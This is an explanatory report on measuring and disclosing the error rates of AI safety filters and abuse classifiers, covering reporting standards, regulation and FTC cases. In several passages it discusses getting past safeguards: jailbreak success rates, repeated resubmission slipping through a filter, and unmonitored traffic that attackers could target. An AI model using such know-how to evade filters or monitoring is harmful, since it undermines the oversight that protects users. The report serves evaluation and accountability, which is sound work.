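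Professional biologists have gained less from these changes, because Anthropic still sends life-science research to its Opus models and offers a separate access programme for vetted scientists. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Turner praised the newest version but warned that anyone doing real biology work would probably still hit a guardrail.

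## What a report needs before two claims can be compared

In August, Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology-related reroutings without giving a miss rate for the new filter. AI companies have no agreed list of figures to publish alongside such a claim, so each picks its own. Medicine and the antivirus industry had the same problem earlier and wrote rules to deal with it.

### Diagnostic tests and antivirus software

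A diagnostic test can look excellent in a study because the researchers left out difficult patients or confirmed the diagnosis mainly in people who tested positive. Medical researchers published the STARD checklist (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) in 2003 and revised it in 2015 to help readers spot such problems. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, authors who follow it define the test and the reference test that counts as the truth, and report when each was done and how patients moved through the study. They also report the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, with confidence intervals, and state whether they chose the threshold before seeing the results.

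Reporting the flow of patients exposes verification bias. In the earlier biopsy example, a flow diagram would show that only 1,027 of the 10,000 patients who took the test had a biopsy, so a reader would know to distrust the recall of 97%. Timing matters because a tumour can grow between a scan and a biopsy. A policy change between an AI filter's block and the review, like Anthropic's change on searches for software vulnerabilities, can have a similar effect.

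In September 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended STARD to AI with 18 new or modified items. These cover the datasets, the AI system and how researchers evaluated it, and bias between groups of patients. The project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that the extension was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance, which made it hard for readers to judge the studies or compare their accuracy.

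Checklists like this seem to work, at least modestly. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) cites evidence that they can make research reports more complete, especially where researchers know them well. Complete reporting doesn't fix a bad study, but it makes readers more likely to notice the problems.

Antivirus vendors have advertised detection rates for decades. In 2008, testers and vendors founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), partly because they distrusted many of the tests behind those rates. Some testers had included damaged malware in their samples, which can't infect anything, and marked products down for ignoring it. In its principles, AMTSO therefore tells testers to check that each sample really is malicious or harmless. It also calls for statistically valid results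 and balanced measurement, so that a product can't score well by flagging everything.

AMTSO later adopted a standard under which testers announce their plans in advance and vendors can comment on them. The testing firm NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors in 2018, alleging that the vendors were using the standard to keep out tests they disliked. NSS Labs later withdrew the suit, but a standard for AI filters is likely to face the same suspicion if the companies being tested help write it.

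### OpenAI's model card and its critics

In machine learning, the usual document is the model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short statement of a model's intended use, performance and limitations. One of their two sample cards described a classifier of toxic comments, so the proposal covered filters from the start. Model cards have since become common for AI models, but makers of child-safety classifiers didn't adopt them.

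In April 2026, Mitchell and four other researchers called for such cards in an article for Tech Policy Press. They explained that a company looking for a classifier to detect new abuse images has fewer than five commercial options and usually can't find out how a product works. Some vendors train on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids illegal training data but can miss abuse in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. If a vendor of the second kind tested only on images with visible faces, its recall could look fine but wouldn't cover the other images. The researchers wanted cards to give error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region, and to report results for photographs and AI-generated images separately.

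OpenAI published its card in November. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first for a classifier of this kind. According to ROOST, which makes free safety software, OpenAI reports results in the card for photographs and AI-generated images, and acknowledges weaker performance on images of the youngest children. OpenAI also states there that it has not tested the classifier on video, and explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

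Three of the five people who wrote the April article also worked on the assessment by Rodriguez and colleagues. They particularly valued the detail on how recall trades off against precision, because a safety team needs it to set a threshold and decide when to involve a human reviewer. They also praised OpenAI for disclosing that recall was lower on images tagged as showing Black children, but they still want an investigation of the cause, evidence of improvement, and comparable figures from other vendors.

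The praise isn't fully independent, because one of the three, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which connected OpenAI's classifier to its own software at launch. But the assessment also drew attention to the card's most embarrassing figure. A shorter card with a single average would have attracted less criticism, which is a good reason to make the breakdown compulsory rather than rely on the most candid company to publish it.

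### Guidance for AI safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, deals with filters and other safeguards against misuse directly. It sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access at all.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting it or reviewing it.
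4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and share the reasoning.

A report first needs to state the filter's goal, because readers can't judge whether a percentage is high enough without one. A filter that stops 95% of requests from amateurs may meet the goal of keeping weapons instructions from amateurs, yet fail against a trained chemist who has a month to work on it.

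The institute also published a template of questions for developers, but the third step allows several kinds of evidence, from red-teaming to fixed datasets. Two developers could therefore follow all five steps and still publish results that can't be compared. Turning the evidence into a decision is also hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which builds on the five steps, notes that the field lacks a systematic way to use tests of safeguards to estimate risk.

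The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused on statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft guide to tests that a computer runs and scores. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft tells evaluators to quantify uncertainty, to state whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy, and to avoid claims that go beyond the test.

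NIST's companion publication from February, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is more relevant to detection rates. It distinguishes a system's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second usually needs a wider confidence interval, and NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second.

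Attacks on Anthropic's 2025 classifiers had a 4.4% success rate, with an interval of 4.0% to 4.8%. That interval ignores differences between the ten underlying questions and could be much wider if it included them. Suppose each question had 1,000 prompts and the success rate varied between questions with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The standard error of the average success rate for questions in general would then be 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. The 95% interval would run from about 1.5% to 7.3%, using the t-distribution because there are only ten questions. More prompts about the same ten questions would hardly narrow it.

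NIST also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. It found that a group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two tasks, but answered the same question less consistently in the second. Inconsistency matters in a filter because users can resubmit a blocked request. If the filter has a 17% chance of missing the request on each try, a user who keeps resubmitting it will get through after about six tries on average.

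Neither NIST publication is specifically about filters, and a later practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes tests of safeguards such as filters, along with red-teaming and the interpretation of results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and wrote a reporting checklist called STREAM, but its first version covers only benchmarks of what a model knows about chemistry and biology. Outsiders can at least use such a checklist without a developer's help, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) shows by comparing STREAM with three model reports that companies had published before the checklist existed.

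GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closest to listing the figures a report on a filter should include. Its recommendations include reporting results on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, false positive rates on harmless prompts, and how easily attackers can get past the safeguards. They cover only biology, but most would also suit other harms.

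### A minimum report

A usable form can combine these sources in eleven fields. The first is the unit and the denominator, because without them readers will compare a share of messages with a share of users, or mistake a proactive rate for a detection rate. The second is coverage, because readers will otherwise assume that 95% recall also applies to traffic the filter never processed.

The third field is the source, date and mix of the test examples. The source shows whether the attacks came from real users or from a program that reworded a small set of questions. The date shows whether the developer could have trained on a public test set and whether the test includes recent jailbreaks. The mix of harmful and harmless examples lets readers adjust precision and F1 for the base rate.

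The fourth field covers who or what produced the labels and how often they are wrong, in each direction separately. One agreement figure isn't enough. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 items and the labeller calls 700 of them harmful. The labeller agreed with experts on 90% of a sample in which half the items were harmful. If the labeller's mistakes don't depend on the filter's, we can correct the apparent precision:

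true precision = (apparent precision − e) / (s − e)

Here s is the share of harmful items that the labeller calls harmful, and e is the share of harmless items that the labeller calls harmful. If the labeller is wrong equally often on harmful and harmless items, s is 90%, e is 10%, and true precision is 75%. If the labeller catches every harmful item but also calls 20% of harmless items harmful, agreement is still 90%, but true precision is 62.5%.

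The fifth field is the threshold and the date the developer chose it. Reporting the threshold keeps a vendor from quoting the recall of a strict setting next to the false positive rate of a lenient one. The date matters because a developer who has already seen the test results can choose whichever threshold happens to look best on those examples.

Sixth, the form needs the four counts, with intervals. Readers can calculate every ratio from them, including those the vendor doesn't advertise. The form also needs a fifth count for items on which the system gave no verdict, since evaluators can score these either way, as with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2.

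Two fields cover live traffic. The first gives the flag rate and the precision of the flags, which a deployer needs to estimate how many reviewers to hire or how many customers the filter will annoy. The second gives the estimated number of misses, along with how many unflagged items reviewers read to look for them, from which range of scores, and with what weights. Without the number of items read, a reader can't tell whether a company that reports "no misses found" checked 125,000 conversations or 50.

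The ninth field is a breakdown by category of harm, language and group of people. An average can easily hide poor recall in one language. If 98% of the test is in English, with a recall of 95%, and 2% is in Swahili, with a recall of 50%, overall recall is still 94%.

The tenth field is how much effort expert testers spent, because recall on a fixed set of requests doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to find a request that gets past the safeguards. It should include the testers' skills and tools, what counted as success, and the hours every tester spent, whether or not they succeeded. GovAI also recommends reporting how well the model performs after a jailbreak, since some jailbreaks make its answers worse.

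The last field is how the tested version differs from the one customers use. Developers change filters often, so a good result may come from a filter they have since replaced. The evaluator SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard and tests models as close as possible to their deployed configuration, including tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. GovAI would go further and have developers report on each major configuration separately, because the same model may have different filters on different platforms.

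### The form applied to two claims

The table fills in the form for two claims Anthropic made in 2026. The first is that the final version of its new classifiers refuses 0.05% of traffic and that outside testers found one high-risk vulnerability in it. The second is that Claude, when assessing its own conversations, flags 78% of the potentially harmful ones at a 1% false positive rate.

| Field | 2026 classifiers | Self-assessment |
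|---|---|---|
| Unit and denominator | All queries; attack attempts | Conversations that a stronger classifier flags |
| Coverage | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, without affecting users | Each conversation, after Claude answers |
| Test examples | Real queries; attacks by paid testers on eight questions | Conversations, with a separate result for high-priority ones |
| Labels and their error | Attacks: models grade answers against rubrics. Live queries: **blank** | The stronger classifier's verdicts; its own error: **blank** |
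| Threshold | Two earlier versions: refuse 0.1% of a public chat dataset | 1% false positive rate |
| Four counts | Attacks: 1 vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Live queries: **blank** | Rates of agreement; counts against human labels: **blank** |
| Live flag rate and precision | 0.05% of queries; precision: **blank** | **Blank** |
| Estimated misses | **Blank** | 22% of the stronger classifier's flags; harm that both missed: **blank** |
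| Category, language, group | Questions on four kinds of weapon; refusals by users' profession: **blank** | A test on hacking and fraud with training examples removed |
| Expert effort | 1,736 hours in total; 30 for the one success | Attackers' success against a live-filter version: 54% |
| Version tested and deployed | Tested in December 2025; match with current filters: **blank** | Claude Fable 5; Fable 5.2: **blank** |

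This information isn't enough to rank the two systems. We have the classifiers' refusal rate and a measure of attackers' effort, but not their recall on real harmful queries. The only figure for self-assessment is its agreement with another model. The two systems also do different jobs, so a company might reasonably use both.

Some of the missing figures would take little work to obtain. If reviewers labelled about 400 randomly chosen refusals, Anthropic would know the classifiers' precision to within five percentage points. At five minutes each, that is 33 hours of work, compared with the 1,736 hours that testers spent attacking the final version. Anthropic could also use the result to convert the refusal rate into a false positive rate. For self-assessment, reviewers could label a similar sample of the stronger classifier's flags to estimate how many are correct. Estimating what both systems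 missed would take far more reading, because rare misses are hard to find in any live traffic.

Anthropic's form has many visible blanks because the company published enough to fill the other cells. A vendor that advertises only "blocks 95% of threats" would leave nearly the whole form empty, but nobody normally draws up a form for such a vendor. The April article calls this a tragedy of first movers, in which no company wants to publish imperfect figures while its competitors publish none. ROOST's moderation software, Coop, partly remedies this by including a model card by default for every outside tool it connects to, even if all the fields are empty, so users can see when a vendor has disclosed nothing.

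### The case against a fixed form

The April article supports publishing a filter's weaknesses, though some people worry that this helps attackers. It argues that attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that computer security experts broadly agree that relying solely on secrecy does more harm than good. It recommends several layers of protection, so that getting past one isn't enough.

This answer is convincing for chatbots, because anyone with an account can try requests and see which ones fail. It is less convincing for a classifier of child abuse images. Anyone who uploads such an image to test the classifier risks being reported to the authorities, so a published gap may tell people something they couldn't have safely found out themselves. But a recall figure for a whole group of images doesn't show anyone how to alter a particular image to get past the classifier, and the company's customers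 can use the figure to send more of those images to human reviewers.

Coverage is the sensitive field, because attackers can move to traffic they know goes unread. A company could publish the share of traffic that goes unread and tell only trusted outsiders which traffic that is. The AI Security Institute's principles suggest this kind of arrangement, in which third parties review the justification and the public gets a possibly redacted version.

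A second worry is that once everyone reports recall at a 1% false positive rate, developers may improve that number even if performance elsewhere gets worse, or train on examples that resemble the test. Hidden test data helps with the training problem. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The April article proposes a similar arrangement for child-abuse images, using a closed server run by a trusted organization such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

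A developer can submit many versions and advertise the best one even when the test data is hidden. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 90%, and tests each on its own random sample of 200 harmful items. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 93% on average. The form should record how many versions the developer tested, and an evaluator could require a plan in advance, as AMTSO's standard does.

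The live-traffic fields are harder to game because the developer doesn't choose what users send. A developer could still raise its measured precision by broadening its definition of harm, so that some former false alarms count as correct flags. The fourth field therefore has to include the policy behind the labels. No form will end this kind of gaming, but letting vendors pick one number and omit the rest, as they do now, is easier to game than any of the alternatives.

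The last objection is that harms differ too much for one form. In grooming, an adult gains a child's trust over many messages, each of which may look innocent, so recall should be measured over the whole exchange between the two people rather than per message. For self-harm, the hours experts spend attacking the system are mostly irrelevant, while false alarms do a particular harm because, according to the April article, overly aggressive detection can put vulnerable young people who are looking for support under surveillance. For weapons, expert effort is essential, but real cases are so rare that the field for live misses may stay nearly empty however hard the company looks.

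Medicine has not settled on a single form either. *AI in Healthcare* examined 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI, 12 of them specific to particular medical fields, and found no universal standard of high quality. This is a reason not to write a separate form for every kind of harm, since a buyer who has to compare 12 different forms is not much better off than one with none. STARD and its AI extension suggest a better model, with a common core and extra items where a technology needs them. For AI filters, the core could be the unit, coverage, examples, labels, threshold, counts and version, because a percentage can't be interpreted without them, whatever the harm. A developer could mark any other field "not applicable" but would have to give a reason. A vendor of weapons filters then couldn't leave out how quickly an expert got past the filter just because that field doesn't apply to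 self-harm.

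## Who can check the claims, and what the law already requires

A vendor can leave its miss rate off a reporting form with little consequence unless a customer or regulator insists on seeing it. Some laws already require companies to report error rates. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for social platforms and messaging services, which used automated filters long before chatbots became popular. Companies have complied while revealing very little.

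### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has required yearly reports on content moderation since February 2024. According to the European Commission, these should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

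The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template to make the transparency reports comparable. The first reports using this template were due at the end of February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

Davy explains in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the template gives every company the same form without defining the metrics, including accuracy. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy information that platforms have published so far "essentially meaningless".

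Suppose a platform's filter removes 1,000 posts, 300 of them by mistake, and the platform reverses 50 of those mistakes on appeal. The company could report an accuracy of 95%, because 950 removals still stand. If it had reviewers recheck the removals instead, it would report 70%. Neither figure covers the harmful posts that the filter missed. Readers can therefore compare removal counts across the harmonised reports, but they can compare accuracy only where companies calculated it the same way.

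Davy shows what an outsider can infer from counts alone. In one quarter of late 2024, Meta took 66.6 million actions against nudity and sexual content, about twice as many as in the quarter before. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably made more mistakes, at least among the decisions that people appealed. But most people don't appeal, so nobody outside the company can calculate its precision from these figures.

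### Three ways to calculate an error rate

EU privacy law normally restricts the scanning of private messages. In 2021, a temporary exemption allowed messaging services to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse if they reported, among other things, the number and rate of their false positives. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the answers of five companies.

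| Company | 2023 | 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, divided by all flags |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Decisions reversed after appeal, divided by all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed, divided by appeals |
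| Microsoft | – | – | Not enough data |

LinkedIn got its 0% by dividing zero reversals by zero appeals, which is undefined. In 2023, users appealed about 254,500 of Meta's 3.6 million decisions and won about 11,600 of those appeals. Meta divided the 11,600 by the 3.6 million, which treats every unappealed decision as correct. Dividing by the number of appeals, as LinkedIn did, would have given Meta an error rate of 4.6%, about 14 times as high.

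Google and Yubo, a social app for young people, both reported one minus precision. Their figures still don't show which company has the better technology, because Google's figures cover only hash matching of known images, while Yubo's cover new images and grooming, which are much harder to detect.

The Commission also mentions that some tools have a false positive rate as low as one in 50 billion. A tool with that rate, run on all 21.3 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2023 and 2024, would on average raise less than one false alarm. Yet Microsoft reversed its initial decisions on 34 items. The rate presumably covers only the chance that software wrongly matches two different images, not other errors, such as someone adding a harmless image to the database by mistake.

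Even the Commission uses "accuracy" in two senses in consecutive sentences. It first reports that Yubo's grooming detection reached an accuracy of 87%, meaning that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flags. It then cites research in which machine learning reached an accuracy of 92%, meaning that 92% of all predictions were correct.

The only errors companies had to report under the rules were false positives, so no company had to estimate how much abuse it missed. A service that finds almost nothing can therefore report a low error rate. Google told the Commission that it monitors the recall of its tools as well as their precision, but it didn't have to publish the results.

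The Commission had adopted a standard form in November 2024, but none of the companies used it for that year's reports, arguing that it had arrived too late. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning is proportionate, meaning whether protecting children justifies the intrusion on users' privacy, but it saw no indications that the scanning was disproportionate.

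In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who has long opposed the scanning, calls it reckless to make the exemption permanent on this basis. He is right that missing data shouldn't count in the exemption's favour, but the same data don't support his claim that error rates are significant either. The highest rate, Yubo's, counts flags on which human moderators decided to take no action.

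In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption for two years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission extends current exemptions for detection of child sexual abuse material*. Governments and the Parliament didn't agree on new rules in time, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning voluntarily. The reporting duty ended when the exemption did, just after the first full year in which companies could have used the standard form.

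### Britain's minimum standards

The UK has written standards for the detection tools themselves. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a platform to use an accredited tool to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse. The government took Ofcom's advice and published the accreditation standards on 4 September 2026 in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*.

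Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), issued in May, sets no minimum recall and no maximum false positive rate. Developers answer a set of questions with evidence. An assessor awards each answer five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. A tool needs at least 80% of the available points on performance metrics and 60% overall. If Ofcom asked five questions about performance metrics, a developer could score zero on one and still reach 80%.

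A tool earns points for the quality of its supporting evidence. The results must show that it can detect the content and suits the services it was built for, but the assessor decides how well it must detect that content. In principle, a badly documented tool that misses 5% of abuse images could fail even though a thoroughly documented one that misses 40% could pass.

Requiring a fixed percentage would probably be worse for now, because without a common test set, a rule requiring 95% recall would favour whichever developer tested on the easiest images. In its draft, Ofcom asks for most of what a good report contains: a measured false positive rate, representative data, comparison with expert judgment, checks for bias between groups, and defences against deliberate evasion. Developers give this evidence to Ofcom, but the draft doesn't require them to publish it.

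Independent tests would make it possible to set a real minimum standard for performance. In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on adding a stage of independent performance testing. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Ofcom decided not to make such tests mandatory for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns. The ban on possessing child abuse images is an obvious legal obstacle to such tests.

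### What general AI rules leave to the developer

Rules for AI models in general are vaguer about filters. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and signatories promise safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks, including jailbreaks. The chapter lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a safeguard.

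Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes its safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code doesn't prescribe a test set, a level of recall or a false positive rate.

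California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to assess whether those measures work. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments. They must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply by disclosing that outsiders had tested very little.

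SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't cover a filter for self-harm or ordinary fraud. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A made-up recall figure for a weapons filter could therefore break the law, although the developer doesn't have to publish one.

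### A specific figure needs matching evidence

Advertising law applies a similar principle to ordinary products. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, explained in a policy statement that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it (FTC, 1984). If an advertisement states or implies a particular level of evidence, such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise, what counts as reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would expect.

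A company is also responsible for reasonable interpretations of its words, even ones it didn't intend. Suppose a vendor's test shows that its filter stops 95% of 10,000 synthetic prompts about chemical weapons. If the vendor advertises that the filter "blocks 95% of jailbreaks", a customer could reasonably take this to mean jailbreaks in general, and the vendor would need evidence about those.

The closest case to date concerns Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that the company neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text.

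The students had also published results for other kinds of text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy, so the result it advertised was real but didn't apply to their texts.

When it announced the case, the FTC described the 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who called the tool no better than a coin toss. This confused accuracy with recall, the share of AI-written texts the tool caught, which was 53.2%. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the tool correctly passed about 95.8% of the human-written texts, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of human writing, while a coin toss would flag half. The comparison is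 fair only for a customer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be caught, and the complaint makes that narrower point. Workado's claim was unsupported either way.

Accuracy here also depends on the mix of texts. If only one text in ten were AI-written, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 91.5%. A seller could have raised the advertised figure 17 points by testing on more human writing.

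In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), this evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. This duty would be useful for every seller of a filter, but the order binds only Workado. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that other companies will probably need information about a model's training and testing, although the standards of evidence for AI claims are still developing.

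### One error in 100,000

In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over a much smaller percentage. The Dallas company sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or less than one per 100,000, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model produces.

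By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors before they could say with 95% confidence that the rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours.

The attorney general's office said its investigation found that the advertised figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement, and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company also said the industry lacks a system for classifying hallucinations by risk. That makes its own rate of severe hallucinations harder to interpret, because the rate depends on who decides which ones count as severe.

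For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric about its AI's outputs, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The first option would fix many of the problems with detection percentages, because the advertisement would have to reveal the denominator. But an explanation doesn't show that the number is right, and only the second option requires anyone outside the company to check it.

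Unfortunately, both cases can also discourage companies from publishing figures unless the law requires them to. Under advertising law, a company that advertises 98.3% takes a legal risk that a company advertising "industry-leading safeguards" mostly avoids, because a vague boast is harder to disprove.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

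The demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, privacy policies and marketing materials. FTC staff could use the marketing and internal documents to compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what the companies knew at the time. The agency is still investigating and has not found that either company misled anyone. On the same day as the first demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

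An investigation like this can obtain almost any document a company has, which makes it more powerful than a reporting duty. But the FTC usually keeps what it collects confidential, and a case can take years, so a hospital or school choosing a filter this month needs another way to check the claims.

### Four ways to check a claim

Outsiders can verify different parts of a company's report by different methods.

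| Method | What it can verify | Access needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set held by a third party | The four counts at a given threshold; results by category, language and group | Permission to run the filter and see its scores | The developer may see the items; some are illegal or dangerous to hold |
| Outside expert testing | Expert effort; how useful the model's answers are after a jailbreak | Accounts the company won't close; a version without safeguards | Testers learn attacks that work, and possibly weapons details |
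| Auditor's random sample of live traffic | Flag rate, precision, coverage and label errors | Conversations, verdicts and system logs | Users' privacy; contracts with business customers |
| Deployer's own trial | Flag rate and false alarms among its own users | The product and a record of its verdicts | Very few harmful requests; terms that forbid attacks |

A third party that tests a filter on a hidden test set should get the filter's scores as well as its verdicts. It could then calculate recall at every threshold and check whether the advertised threshold makes the filter look better than others would. Detailed scores would show an attacker how close each failed attempt came to passing, so developers can reasonably withhold them from ordinary customers. But that is a poor reason to withhold them from a tester bound by contract.

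Expert testers depend on the company's goodwill. The company might close an ordinary account after a few attempts to get help with a biological weapon, so it has to grant testers an exemption, and it can decline to invite a harsh tester back. The law could reduce this dependence by giving a public body the right to choose the testers. The company is justified in keeping a particular attack secret until it has fixed the weakness, but it can usually publish the hours of testing and the number of successful attacks straight away.

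The privacy objection to audits is strongest for live traffic, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and few expect an outsider to read it. An auditor can limit the intrusion by checking a sample of the company reviewers' labels. Suppose the company's staff label 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations, and the auditor rereads only 60 of those, also chosen at random, on the company's own computers. If the auditor agrees with all 60 labels, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the company's labelling error rate.

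The same approach doesn't work for misses. When harm is rare, an auditor would have to read well over 100,000 harmless conversations to establish a high recall, which no privacy regulator should accept and no company would pay for. A better method is to plant test requests in the live system, through ordinary-looking accounts, and see which ones reach a reviewer. This tests both the filter and the logging in the version customers use. The result applies only to requests like the planted ones.

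Planted requests are especially good at finding gaps in coverage if the auditor sends some through every route to the model. A single request on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors held 133 million unfiltered exchanges could have revealed the problem in an afternoon. If those platforms carried 0.1% of all traffic, 100 requests spread at random across that traffic would have had about a 90% chance of missing them.

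Deployers can check false alarms without anyone's permission. If a company has 20,000 requests a month, nearly all harmless, and the vendor's claimed false positive rate of 0.05% is right, the company should see about ten false alarms a month. With exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.02% to 0.09%, so one month of data could rule out a rate of 0.2%. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, the company receives only two harmful requests that month. Catching both would be compatible with a recall of 20%, so the company has to get its evidence about recall from somebody else's test.

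### Auditors who already exist

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits aren't yet a check on detection rates. Davy finds that the early ones barely address how to measure whether moderation works. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reviewed the audits and found that results were steadily improving but content moderation and transparency reporting remained challenging.

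Article 40 of the Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from these platforms. Davy thinks this could give outsiders the precision and recall figures that companies calculate for themselves, though it will take time to see what researchers get.

Researchers can sometimes check a company's claims without private data. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compares Instagram's records of individual moderation decisions with the totals in its transparency reports and with its risk assessments. This method takes few resources and doesn't require the company's cooperation. It can expose contradictions, but it can't detect a mistake that the company repeats in every document.

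### What companies keep back, and why

Developers have several reasons to withhold details. Publishing which traffic a monitor skips would help attackers, publishing examples could expose users, and rivals could copy a filter from a full description of it. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify what they removed.

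In 2019, a group of independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall for both its automated systems and its human reviewers. Facebook gave another reason for not doing so, saying that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Davy points out that Facebook already used them internally, and that more than six years later it still hadn't published them. Careful reviewers do often disagree, but Facebook could have dealt with this by publishing how often they disagree alongside the results.

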